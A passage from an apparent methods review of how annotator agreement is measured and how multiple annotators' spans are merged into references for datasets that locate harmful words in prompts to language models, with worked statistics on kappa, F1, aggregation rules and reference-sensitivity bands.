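Kappa's model of chance also fits spans poorly. It assumes that a guessing annotator scatters marks over separate words, but real annotators mark continuous stretches. Suppose two people each mark a continuous 12-word span, the same length as C's, at a random place in the 19-word prompt. Their spans must overlap by at least five words and share about nine on average. Their kappa would average 0.41 even though neither had read the prompt.

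But leaving out the correction doesn't solve this problem, because the same random spans would have an average F1 of 0.78, higher than the 0.67 for A and B. Readers who saw only the F1 values could conclude that the guessers were more reliable than A and B. In a 119-word prompt, random 12-word spans would have an average F1 of only about 0.11.

Omitting chance correction is easiest to justify for short spans in long documents, because kappa over words is close to F1 there. For short prompts, researchers could report F1 next to the F1 of randomly placed spans of the same lengths. HateXplain's appendix makes a similar comparison for IoU, using randomly picked tokens.

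### Which published figures can be compared

Different measures of agreement can give different values and can also rank annotations differently by reliability. Brena and colleagues report a unitized alpha and two versions of F1 that give partial credit. One version pairs the annotators' passages by similarity of wording and the other by similarity of meaning.

| Type of passage | Unitized alpha | F1, paired by wording | F1, paired by meaning |
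|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Conclusion | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Average over all five types | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The law students agreed most on background facts when agreement was measured by alpha, but most on conclusions when it was measured by the score in the last column. Because the two measures produce different rankings, no conversion factor can turn one into the other.

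*Something Just Like TRuST* compares its alpha of 0.55 for spans, calculated with MASI, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 from Toxic Spans and describes its agreement as in line with earlier work. The matching numbers are not evidence of equal agreement, because MASI can give a much lower value than kappa for the same annotations, as it does for A and B. But most of TRuST's spans are a single word or a whole sentence, so partial overlaps like A and B's may be less common, which makes the size of the difference hard to predict.

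Even two kappas can mean different things if the annotators marked different shares of the text. When both annotators mark the same share p of the words, pooled kappa and F1 are related by

F1 = κ + (1 − κ) × p.

A kappa of 0.55 thus corresponds to an F1 of 0.57 if annotators mark 5% of the words and 0.78 if they mark half. Readers can make this conversion, at least approximately, when a paper reports both kappa and the share of text marked. The resulting F1 applies only to the unit that kappa was calculated over, so a kappa over characters gives an F1 over characters.

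Verbal labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" don't make different span measures comparable. James notes that the familiar scales for these labels were developed for kappa-type coefficients and that F1 and gamma have no standard scale. The safest comparisons use one measure on the same texts, with the same unit and the same treatment of empty annotations. Such comparisons, made before and after instructions change, can show whether the new instructions helped annotators agree.

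Readers can also compare the F1 between annotators with a system's F1 if both use the same rule and the same texts. Comparing a system's F1 with the annotators' kappa is a mistake. On prompts where annotators agreed as A and B do, a system with an F1 of 0.60 would seem to beat their kappa of 0.54 but would fall short of their F1 of 0.67. James adds that agreement is not a hard ceiling on performance. A system can match a merged reference more closely than two annotators match each other, because merging can remove some of their individual quirks.

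## How much annotators agree about harm, and why they differ

Published agreement scores for spans range from below zero to above 0.8, and agreement on whether a whole prompt is harmful also varies widely. The choice of measure explains only part of this variation. Projects also differ in their texts, their instructions and how much they leave to annotators' judgment.

### Agreement on spans in four projects

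The alpha of 0.55 for spans in *Something Just Like TRuST* comes from three students who had completed three rounds of training and checked the existing toxicity labels as they worked. They marked an entire sentence rather than individual words in 33% of cases, and MASI similarity is very low when one annotator marks the sentence and another marks only a word or two. If one marked only "bypass" in the licence prompt and another marked all 19 words, their similarity would be 1/19 × 2/3, or 0.04, even if both objected to the same thing.

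Agreement was much higher in *ToxiSpanSE* (Sarker, Sultana and colleagues, 2023), which studied comments that programmers write when they review each other's code. Two of the researchers independently marked the toxic parts of 3,757 comments that an earlier project had labelled toxic, using that project's written rubric. Alpha was 0.81 over 84,951 tokens. The two disagreed at least partly on 928 comments and settled these by discussion.

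Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026), in *MUTEX*, report a kappa of 0.82 and an alpha of 0.81 at the word level for 14,342 Urdu texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube. They don't say how many people marked each text, or whether they measured agreement before or after an adjudication step that they say reduced variation between annotators by about 15%.

*A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement at the other extreme, on 1,983 Wikipedia comments. Data science students, usually five per comment, marked vulgar language and the targets of toxic remarks. Alpha was 0.05 for vulgar language and −0.05 for targets, about what random marking would give. The students agreed more on whether a comment was toxic, with an alpha of 0.57.

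| Texts | Annotators per text | Measure | Agreement on spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu posts, news and YouTube texts | Not stated | Kappa over words | 0.82 |
| Toxic code review comments | 2 | Alpha over tokens | 0.81 |
| Toxic posts from several datasets | 3 | Alpha with MASI | 0.55 |
| Wikipedia comments, vulgar language | Usually 5 | Alpha | 0.05 |
| Wikipedia comments, targets | Usually 5 | Alpha | −0.05 |

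The two lowest values may understate how much the students agreed. Pachinger and colleagues do not explain what counted as an item in the calculation, but their charts include only spans that at least one student marked. If the calculation also left out spans that no one marked, that would sharply lower a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. For example, if two annotators mark ten spans each and have eight in common, their F1 is 0.80, but their kappa over the 12 marked spans is −0.20.

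### Explicit insults, training and domain

Differences between measures don't explain why the code reviewers agreed more than TRuST's students. Sarker and colleagues' two raters marked exactly the same tokens in 75% of the comments, so their average MASI similarity was at least 0.75, and their alpha would probably have been above 0.7 if calculated with MASI.

The Urdu kappa may be slightly higher because 46% of the texts are non-toxic, and words that both annotators leave unmarked in those texts raise kappa. Suppose two annotators each mark 30% of the words in the toxic texts, with an F1 of 0.80 between them. If all texts were equally long and neither annotator marked anything in the non-toxic ones, their kappa would be 0.71 on the toxic texts alone and 0.76 on all the texts.

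These figures give little support to the idea that people agree more easily about explicit insults. TRuST's students most often marked slurs, swear words and insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", yet alpha was only 0.55. Toxic Spans, which has a similar vocabulary, had a kappa of about 0.6. In the Wikipedia comments, the definition of vulgarity covered any language unsuitable for civilized discourse, so annotators had to decide for themselves whether "dumb" qualified.

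Training fits the pattern better. The code reviewers were researchers with a detailed rubric, while each student in the Wikipedia project worked through about 200 comments in 1.5 to 2 hours. But TRuST's students trained for three rounds, and their agreement was still only mid-range. The two code reviewers were also on the same research team, so they may have shared habits that a new pair of raters would lack, even with the same rubric.

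A narrow domain could also raise agreement. Many toxic code reviews are toxic because of one word, as in "Yeah that sucked, fixed done", and the raters only saw comments already labelled toxic. However, agreement was just as high on the Urdu texts, which came from three different sources. Those texts are short, averaging seven to nine tokens, and only about 12% contain more than one toxic span, which leaves raters less room to disagree about span boundaries.

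Agreement on spans is therefore not always low. People can agree closely about which words are toxic in short texts, especially when they work from a shared rubric, though the four projects differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. None of the four used prompts to language models. The closest figures for prompts are Islam and Surdeanu's kappas of 0.44 to 0.55 between one expert and a model, so figures of 0.8 are probably too optimistic for prompts like the licence prompt.

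If the Urdu annotators marked similar amounts of text, their kappa implies an F1 of at least 0.82 between them. The best system in *MUTEX* reached 0.60. If the agreement figure is representative of the dataset, most of that gap comes from the system rather than from disputed labels.

### Agreement on whether a prompt is harmful

Agreement on whole prompts depends heavily on which prompts the researchers choose. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two annotators judged 500 prompts and agreed on 94.4% of them (kappa 0.82). In *Paved with True Intents*, kappa was lower, at 0.55, on the 225 prompts that more than one annotator judged. The six student annotators had first practised on 30 shared prompts, so lack of preparation doesn't obviously explain the lower agreement.

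The more likely reason is that the project deliberately chose hard cases, although the paper gives two accounts of how it chose them. According to an appendix, they were prompts that a strong guard model misclassified, but according to the main text, they were prompts to which three classifiers together gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. Both methods would favour borderline prompts, but they would not pick the same ones.

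The students used a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers say that most disagreements were one step apart and did not cross the line between safe and harmful. But a one-step disagreement can cross that line, because the two middle categories are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful". If annotators called half of the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that they disagreed about whether a prompt was safe or harmful 22.5% of the time.

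The students reversed 27.5% of the WildGuardMix labels. They changed 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so they were not simply stricter than the original labellers. They changed 18.7% of the prompts marked as adversarial in WildGuardMix (written to get around a model's safeguards) from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others.

The distribution of opinion is hard to see with only a few annotators per prompt. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate all 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers took 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels. Ratings varied most for prompts of moderate to fairly high harm. One such prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm,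 which could be a student's question or a dangerous one.

Li and colleagues also tested what predicts the ratings. Features of the prompts, such as a risk to children, explained about 27% of the variance. The raters' measured traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits. They point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits can explain. Even so, a demographically balanced panel might miss much of the disagreement, because people with similar backgrounds can rate the same prompt very differently.

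Language models used as annotators also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses.

### When one annotator marks nothing

When only one of two annotators finds the licence prompt harmful, the F1 between them is zero, even if they agree about what the words mean and where the phrase about the licence check ends. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning, calls this kind of disagreement about the span "conditional" because it follows directly from an earlier one, in this case about whether the prompt is harmful.

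These cases limit how high agreement on spans can be. In the example above, with a kappa of 0.55 and half of the prompts called harmful, the annotators split on 22.5% of prompts and both find harm in 38.75%. Even if their spans are identical whenever both mark one, their average F1 over prompts that either annotator marked is 38.75 / 61.25, or 0.63. On the *SalamahBench* prompts, both annotators found harm in 390 and split on 28, so the limit would be 0.93.

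If the spans overlapped only as much as A's and B's do, the two averages would fall to 0.42 and 0.62. The annotators would have the same boundary habits in both cases, but a reader comparing the averages might conclude that one group was much worse at marking spans.

Many projects avoid this effect by settling whether a text is harmful before annotators locate the harm, as Sarker and colleagues did. Their alpha of 0.81 measures agreement on where the toxicity is in texts that others had already labelled toxic. But a localizer in actual use receives unlabelled prompts, so it must also judge whether each one is harmful.

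Annotators who disagree about a label may still highlight similar words. In HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words highlighted by annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive. The highlights had an average IoU of 0.586, slightly higher than the 0.568 for annotators who chose the same label. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators who disagreed saw the same evidence but applied different thresholds.

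This conclusion is plausible, but HateXplain's procedure weakens the evidence for it. Annotators highlighted words to justify the majority's label, so someone who had voted "offensive" may have been explaining why the post was hateful. The comparison also provides little evidence about annotators who see no harm in a post, since they would have no words to highlight if they followed their own view.

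### Five causes of disagreement

Oesterling and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement because each needs a different response: annotators who misunderstand the task need better training, unclear instructions need rewriting, and when annotators hold different values, someone has to decide whose views the labels should represent. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) also includes problems with the text and true randomness as sources. For spans, it helps to distinguish five causes: different policies, different readings of intent, different habits about where a span starts and ends, harm that isn't contained in any single phrase, and error.

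**Different policies.** Annotators can understand a prompt the same way but draw the line for harm in different places. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters judged how harmful prompts were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they put the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). A yes-or-no label would turn this difference in threshold into disagreement. For the licence prompt, one annotator might count any way around copy protection as harmful, while another might count only danger to people.

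Unclear instructions can also make annotators disagree. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 conversations with chatbots, each rated by 123 people. Some raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, and the policy did not settle whether they were right. The researchers note that unclear wording is hard to separate from a difference in values, because whoever clarifies the wording has to choose between the values.

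Two annotators applying the same policy can disagree about what the user wants. Annotators in *Paved with True Intents* had to state each user's goal in one sentence, using only the prompt and assuming no motive that the text did not support. Under this rule, they could not assume that the person who wrote the licence prompt had lost a key, or that the software was stolen.

People can still disagree about the user's goal. To check an automatic judge, two people compared 100 model-written descriptions of intent with descriptions by human annotators and decided whether each of the model's descriptions misrepresented the user's goal. They agreed on 80% of them, for a kappa of 0.60. They could see both the prompt and an annotator's description, so deciding on the intent from the prompt alone is probably harder.

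Annotators who otherwise agree may still mark different words. Pachinger and colleagues examined 30 target spans that three students had marked and two had not, and found that 29 of the 30 were real targets. In 16 cases, the comment mentioned the target more than once. Some students marked the first mention and others marked the one nearest the worst insult, so they could agree on who was being attacked without marking any of the same words. The researchers recommend clearer instructions for such cases.

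In a second task for *DisaBench*, raters judged whether model responses were harmful. Kappa averaged 0.31, but it was only 0.09 for responses that expressed pity and 0.18 for erasure (treating people as if they did not exist). Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. The raters judged whole responses, but their disagreement suggests that spans would be hardest to mark for pity and erasure. Pity can lie in the tone of a whole paragraph, and an omission has no words to mark. Annotators might reasonably mark everything, choose a representative phrase or mark nothing.

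Some disagreements come from annotators' mistakes. Pachinger and colleagues read 50 spans that three of five students had marked as vulgar. Ten were clearly vulgar and six clearly were not, so about a third of these disagreements involved an apparent error. Most of the rest were debatable or depended on context. Of 60 comments on which the students split three to two about toxicity, 11 had a clear answer. Errors may therefore be more common when annotators mark spans than when they label whole comments, although the samples are small and the researchers decided which cases were clear.

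Adding annotators won't necessarily correct a mistake that many of them share. In the chatbot study, raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's replies, but some consistently labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Annotators locating the harmful part of a prompt could make a similar mistake by marking whatever seems unpleasant, even if it isn't part of the request.

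### The same word under different instructions

Instructions can produce opposite labels for the same word, even if every annotator follows them carefully, as the contrasting rules in *DANGERLENS* and REMEDy show. The words in *DANGERLENS* came from a readout of a model's internal states, and raters scored each one on a three-point scale:

- 1 for a word that indicates no harm, such as "how" or "step".
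- 2 for a word that is related to harm but not specific, such as "child" as the identity of a victim.
- 3 for a concrete harmful concept, such as a harmful action, a tool or a way to avoid detection.

Raters must not count harm that comes only from the surrounding request. In the licence prompt, "bypass" might therefore score 3 as a method of evasion, while "licence", "check" and "software" would score lower. A reference made from the words that scored 3 would then contain only "bypass". B's span would have perfect recall against that reference but a precision of 1/8, or 0.13.

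REMEDy's annotators must consider context, so "kill the lights" counts as harmless. Context also matters in code reviews. Sarker and colleagues note that words such as "kill" and "die" have other meanings in software, where a programmer might "kill" a process. Under the *DANGERLENS* rule, "kill" on its own would probably score 3. Even if REMEDy's annotators agreed perfectly with one another, and *DANGERLENS*'s did too, a system trained on one set of labels would still do badly on the other.

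Even under the *DANGERLENS* manual, raters can't ignore context completely. The manual's definition of a 3 includes words that a harmful answer would be likely to mention, and raters can judge that only by reading the request. Two raters scored the same 100 items and agreed on 94% under a rule that tolerated some differences. If the rule accepted scores one step apart, the raters disagreed only when one gave a 1 and the other a 3, and two people choosing scores at random would agree 78% of the time. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that the raters used context in the same way.

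### Strict guidelines or a record of different views

Researchers differ on whether to reduce annotator disagreement or preserve it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a paradigm for each aim. The prescriptive paradigm is meant to reduce disagreement by having annotators apply one view, written down in detailed guidelines, while the descriptive paradigm preserves it by having them give their own views.

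The main argument for the prescriptive approach is that many systems have to apply one policy consistently. A social media company, for example, needs labels that follow its rules, whatever its annotators think. Disagreement then helps with quality control, because it shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. But no guidelines cover every case, and whoever writes them may overlook the views of people who weren't involved.

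The descriptive approach shows which cases people dispute and whether groups see them differently, so researchers can test how acceptable a system's decisions would be to different users. But a representative sample of views may require dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and a mistake can look exactly like a sincere difference of opinion. Readers also lose a common check on quality, because low agreement is no longer a sign of poor labels.

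Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view of whether the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
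| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference, and annotators who received it seem to have fallen back on their own views. Projects that define harm in only a sentence or two may therefore find that annotators apply the definition differently. The experiment covered labels for whole posts, so it doesn't show whether guidelines would have as large an effect on labels for spans. The high kappa shows that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but it doesn't show that the guidelines define harm correctly.

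Pachinger and colleagues (2025) favor the descriptive approach. They argue that if a classifier learns only one view of toxicity, the majority or an arbitrary group of annotators decides what everyone else may read or write. They published each student annotator's labels separately and found that five annotations per comment were enough to separate real differences of opinion from errors, though they had to read the disputed comments themselves to do so. Five labels can show that a comment is contentious, but not how opinion divides among the public, especially since most of the students were aged 19 to 26.

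How a project prepares its annotators may matter more than its stated approach. The 2025 dataset uses the same annotation scheme as *AustroTox* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), an earlier collection of Austrian newspaper comments. The researchers meant the AustroTox guidelines to be prescriptive but had little time to train annotators, and alpha for offensiveness was 0.49. They call the 2025 project descriptive, and its alpha was 0.57. The two datasets differ in language and source, but there is no sign that the prescriptive intention alone raised agreement. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets between the two approaches neither apply one view consistently nor record different views in a usable form.

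For harm localization, the two approaches can be combined because they suit different judgments. Annotators' values determine whether they think it is harmful to bypass a licence check on software one may have paid for, and there are good reasons to keep their different answers. The choice to include "on my translation software" in the span is mostly a matter of convention, so a written rule can settle it without discarding anyone's view of the harm. Annotators could first record whether they consider the prompt harmful and why, and then mark the words under a fixed boundary rule. Researchers could also learn from the recorded reason why C included "tell me how to", which they can't tell from the span alone.

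## Combining several annotators into one reference

Most scoring programs accept only one reference per prompt, so researchers with spans from several annotators must merge them, choose among them, or change the scoring to use them all.

### The rules applied to the licence prompt

A, B and C marked 4, 8 and 12 words of the licence prompt, and each longer span contains the shorter ones. Three common rules for combining the spans therefore each return a different annotator's span. Intersection keeps the words that every annotator marked, which gives A's span. Majority vote, the rule in Toxic Spans, keeps the words that more than half of them marked, which gives B's. Union keeps every word that anyone marked, which gives C's.

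| Rule | Reference | Words | F1 of A's span | F1 of C's span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | A's span | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Majority vote | B's span | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Union | C's span | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A system that marks A's four words beats one that marks C's twelve under intersection and loses to it under the other two rules.

Each new annotator can only enlarge the union and shrink the intersection, so if one careless person highlights the whole message, the union becomes the whole message. A majority vote limits the effect of a single careless annotator, but it can treat disagreement about whether a prompt is harmful as disagreement about which words are harmful. Suppose a fourth annotator considers the licence prompt harmless and marks nothing. The words "on my translation software" now have two votes out of four, which is not a majority, so the reference shrinks from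 B's span to A's.

Some projects combine rules. *Actors, Frames and Arguments* (2026), a study of climate coverage in financial news, takes a majority vote over tokens and also merges annotators' spans when their pairwise F1 is above 0.7, using the earliest start and the latest end. B's and C's spans have an F1 of 0.80, so merging would produce C's span, while the vote would produce B's.

Adjudication leaves the decision to another person or to a discussion between the annotators, as in the code review project. Unlike a vote, adjudication can correct mistakes and take reasons into account. But when both annotators have a good case, the adjudicator needs a convention for choosing between them. In *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false statements in news stories, one annotator sometimes marked a single long span where another marked several short ones. If both choices were valid, the researchers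 chose the short spans. This makes the reference more consistent, but a system that tends to mark long spans will lose points for a choice the researchers considered valid.

The simplest rule is to keep one annotator's spans and ignore the others. This ensures that a person chose every reference span, but it also treats that annotator's habits as correct.

### When a vote leaves no reference

Suppose three annotators all find the licence prompt harmful, but one marks only "bypass", another only "licence check" and another only "translation software". No word has more than one vote, so the majority and intersection references are both empty. Under the Toxic Spans rule for empty references, a system that marks "bypass the licence check" would score 0, and a system that marks nothing would score 1. The union would contain all five marked words.

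A vote can also produce a reference that no annotator marked. If the annotators mark "tell me how to bypass", "bypass the licence check" and "licence check on my translation software", only "bypass", "licence" and "check" get two votes, so the reference is two fragments with "the" missing between them. A system that returns "bypass the licence check" loses precision for including "the", and if the program compares whole spans exactly, the system scores zero.

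Researchers can catch empty references by having annotators vote on whether the prompt contains harm and, separately, on which words are harmful. If most annotators found harm but no word has a majority, the prompt can go to an adjudicator instead of entering the dataset as harmless.

### An undocumented default in a benchmark for personal information

Outsiders can rarely test how much an aggregation rule mattered, because many datasets include only the merged reference. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, worked from the full annotation record of one benchmark. It covers 24,939 prompts from customer service in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic, in which annotators had marked personal information such as names and phone numbers. The record contains up to four labellings of each prompt:

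- **First pass and second pass:** two independent annotations of nearly every prompt. The paper calls them Annotators A and B, but the record does not identify the people, and several may have worked on each pass.
- **Delivered reference:** the labels that the pipeline supplied as correct.
- **Reviewer reference:** a fresh annotation by experts, available for about a tenth of the prompts.

All four labellings exist for 2,628 prompts.

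The two passes had an F1 of 79.6 out of 100, counting spans as matches only if they had the same boundaries and type of information. Kulshreshtha and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to boundaries, such as whether to mark "Dr. Anna Berg" or "Anna Berg" (an invented example, since the real prompts are confidential). Their evidence is that when the boundaries matched, the types nearly always did too, which rules out types as the main problem. But exact matching counts both a name with different boundaries and a name that one pass missed as disagreements, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two.

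The pipeline was supposed to send disagreements to a third pass for adjudication, but it skipped some of them. In 98.7% of the skipped cases, the delivered reference kept the first pass. This happened on 10.6% of all prompts, and no released description of the benchmark mentioned it. When the third pass took place, the delivered reference matched the second pass slightly more often than the first, so the preference for the first pass came from keeping it by default in the skipped cases.

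A preference for one annotation pass shows up in a simple count of matches. The delivered reference was identical to the first pass on 83.4% of the 2,628 prompts and to the second on 76.1%. The reviewer reference matched each pass on 70.5%.

### The same output scored against two references

Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored each pass against both references as if the pass were a system's output. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

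| Output | F1, delivered reference | F1, reviewer reference | Change due to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 (3.23 to 6.27) |
| Second pass | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 (0.26 to 3.37) |
| First pass minus second pass | 2.83 | −0.12 | 2.95 (1.97 to 3.87) |

The outputs were the same in both columns, so the choice of reference accounts for all of the change. Changing the reference also removed the first pass's lead. In Hindi, a lead of 3.97 points became a deficit of 1.30. That deficit could be due to chance, but the shift of 5.27 points is too large to be chance.

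In Swedish, the first pass's score moved by only 0.78 points, but the confidence interval runs from −7.42 to 6.58. That range includes the average effect across all six languages, so the result is too uncertain to treat Swedish as an exception that needs explaining. The researchers nevertheless call it a clean null and attribute it to the Swedish reviewer reference, which also leaned towards the first pass.

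Part of the overall effect is circular. When the delivered reference is a copy of the first pass, scoring the first pass against it compares the labels with themselves. An independent system would not have this advantage. Kulshreshtha and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 135 prompts where the delivered reference copied neither pass. The margin moved by 0.10 points, with an interval from −2.81 to 2.94, so the check is inconclusive. A system could still benefit indirectly from the default if it placed boundaries as the first-pass annotators did, for example after training on the delivered labels.

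The study has other limits as a guide to harm localization. Both outputs were human annotations made under the same guidelines, and two AI systems might differ more. All three researchers work for Centific, a company that provides data annotation, with a commercial interest in how buyers judge it. The paper is not promotional, since it documents a fault in a production pipeline, but outsiders cannot check the data because of the company's client agreements.

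Annotators also disagree less about personal information than about harm. They seldom dispute that a phone number is a phone number, but they can reasonably dispute whether the licence prompt contains anything harmful. This suggests that swapping references could move harm scores by more than 4.95 points. However, that figure comes from exact matching, which gives "Anna Berg" no credit against "Dr. Anna Berg", and F1 over words would probably have moved less. The figure is evidence that the choice of reference can matter, but it is not an estimate for harmful prompts.

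### Computing a reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish a reference-sensitivity band next to each score. The band indicates how far a score can move when only the reference changes. Anyone with the annotation record can compute one:

1. Take prompts that have at least two references a researcher could reasonably have adopted, such as a majority vote and an expert's independent labels.
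2. Score the same output against each reference and calculate the difference.
3. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and calculate the difference again. Repeat this many times (2,000 in the study) and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.
4. Do the same for every output. The upper end of the range for the largest difference is the band.

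The band for the personal information benchmark is 6.3 points. It would be 3.4 points if it were based on the second pass, which the default did not favour. Both figures combine all six languages, and the same calculation for Hindi alone gives 10.9 points.

The band is descriptive and does not test significance. A three-point lead can be secure even if the band is six points wide, because changing the reference may lower both systems' scores equally. To compare systems, researchers should apply the same steps to the margin between their scores, as the paper also recommends. In the licence prompt, A's span scores higher than a system that marks everything when the reference is the intersection of the annotators' spans, but lower when it is the union.

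A band also covers only the references that someone tried. If every annotator followed the same questionable instruction, it would affect all the references, and the band's width could be close to zero. FineHarm and *CANS* have one set of labels each, so computing a band for them would require new annotation. Islam and Surdeanu's detector scored lower against an expert's labels than against a model's, which suggests that the band for harmful prompts could be wide.

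### Graded labels in Mu-SHROOM

Researchers can record how many annotators marked each word instead of choosing one reference. HateXplain's weights are a version of this. *UniCoRn* (2026), a benchmark for selecting relevant text from documents, uses a simpler version with two language models, giving text a weight of 2 if both models selected it and 1 if only one did. Applied to A's and B's spans, "bypass the licence check" would get 2 and "on my translation software" would get 1. But *UniCoRn* matches a shorter span to a longer one that contains it only if the shorter span has at least four words, so if A had left out "check", neither span would get the higher weight.

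The most developed example for spans is Mu-SHROOM, a SemEval contest on hallucinations (statements in a model's answer that a reference text does not support). Annotators checked answers in 14 languages from 38 language models against Wikipedia (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). Each answer had at least three annotators, and some English answers had 12.

Annotators were asked to highlight the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. They were also encouraged to focus on content words and use their judgment. Judgment is necessary because, in the licence prompt, deleting two letters turns "bypass the licence check" into "pass the licence check", so an annotator who applied the minimum rule literally would mark only "by".

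The organisers measured agreement by taking all the characters that anyone marked and averaging the share of annotators who marked each one. Counted over words, A, B and C would have an agreement of 24/36, or 0.67. The measure cannot fall to zero. Three annotators with no words in common get 0.33, and 12 get 0.08. Agreement on the test sets ranged from 0.49 for English to 0.87 for Italian. English had the largest pool of annotators, but the organisers found that this explained only part of the gap.

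The contest scored systems in two ways. One was IoU against a majority vote over characters, which determined the official ranking. The other compared the system's confidence in each character with the share of annotators who had marked it. If s_i is that share for character i and p_i is the system's probability that the character belongs to a hallucination, the score is

ρ = Spearman(s, p),

where Spearman's correlation compares the order of the values and ignores their size. It is 1 if the system ranks the characters exactly as the annotators did, around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

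For the licence prompt, the shares are 1 for A's four words, 2/3 for the four that B added, 1/3 for the four that only C marked and 0 for the rest. The table shows how several outputs would score, counting words instead of characters. The cautious system has confidences of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for the same four groups of words.

| System's output | IoU with the majority reference | Correlation with annotators' shares |
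|---|---|---|
| A's span | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B's span | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C's span | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Whole prompt | 0.42 | 0 |
| Cautious system | 0 | 1.00 |

The correlation gives substantial credit to all three annotators' spans and none to marking everything. It also gives the cautious system a perfect score, although none of that system's confidences exceeds 0.5, the contest's default cutoff for marking a character. Similarly, one team's English results had a correlation of 0.42 but an IoU of only 0.03. A calibrated system would have a confidence near 0.67 where two thirds of annotators marked a word. The correlation does not test for this, although Vázquez and colleagues describe it as a measure of calibration.

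*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that scored systems partly by a distance measure, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who chose each label. Its tasks, such as detecting irony, used labels for whole texts, but the same calculation works for individual words. In the licence prompt, the average difference is 0.29 for the cautious system and 0.14 for B's yes-or-no span, so B's span ranks higher by distance, while the cautious system ranks higher by correlation.

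### What the Mu-SHROOM scores reveal about merging

Mu-SHROOM's published baseline scores show how often a majority vote left the reference empty. A program that marked nothing had an IoU of 0.0325 on the English test set, so the majority reference was empty for 5 of 154 answers. The program's correlation score of zero implies that at least one annotator had marked something in each of those five. For Spanish, 13 of 152 references were empty, and someone had marked text in at least 11 of them. Perhaps only one annotator saw an error in some of these answers, so the counts are an upper limit on how often annotators agreed that an answer contained an error but disagreed about where it was.

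Using the correlation would also have changed the official ranking. The winning Spanish system had an IoU of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.01. In Spanish, English and German, its correlation is identical to that of the program that marked everything, so it probably submitted the same confidence for every character. The organisers instead take its scores as a sign that it made good yes-or-no decisions but ranked characters poorly.

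An annotator's score depends on how researchers merge the other annotators' labels. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored each English annotator against the others and found an average character F1 of 0.65 when the others' labels were merged by majority and 0.57 when they were merged by union. But annotator disagreement does not explain most of the variation in systems' results. Across the 14 languages, the correlation between annotators' agreement on an answer and a system's IoU on it was between 0.16 and 0.37.

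### What a harm dataset would need

A harm dataset with graded labels would have to include every annotator's spans, not only the merged ones. Mu-SHROOM did this, and ODESIA's catalogue entry for the Spanish data, *mu shroom 2025 es*, lists yes-or-no labels, graded labels and annotator IDs. Anyone can rebuild the intersection, majority and union references from the shares. The IDs let researchers test whether a reference favours one annotator and use the other kind of scoring in the contest that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, where a system predicts each annotator's choice. For the licence prompt, the system would have to predict A's short span and C's long one separately.

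Three annotators per prompt would be too few to estimate precisely what share of annotators would mark each word. If half of all possible annotators would mark a word, three chosen at random would still all agree about it a quarter of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time for ten. Ten annotators for each of REMEDy's 6,011 prompts would be expensive, but a project could use ten for its test set only. For REMEDy's 900 test prompts, that would be 9,000 annotations.

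Recording separately whether each annotator found the prompt harmful would show whether a share of 1/3 reflects disagreement about boundaries or about whether the prompt is harmful at all. Mu-SHROOM's annotators could write "NO HALLUCINATION" or "UNSURE" in an comment box, and a harm dataset could replace this with a required question that offers equivalent options.

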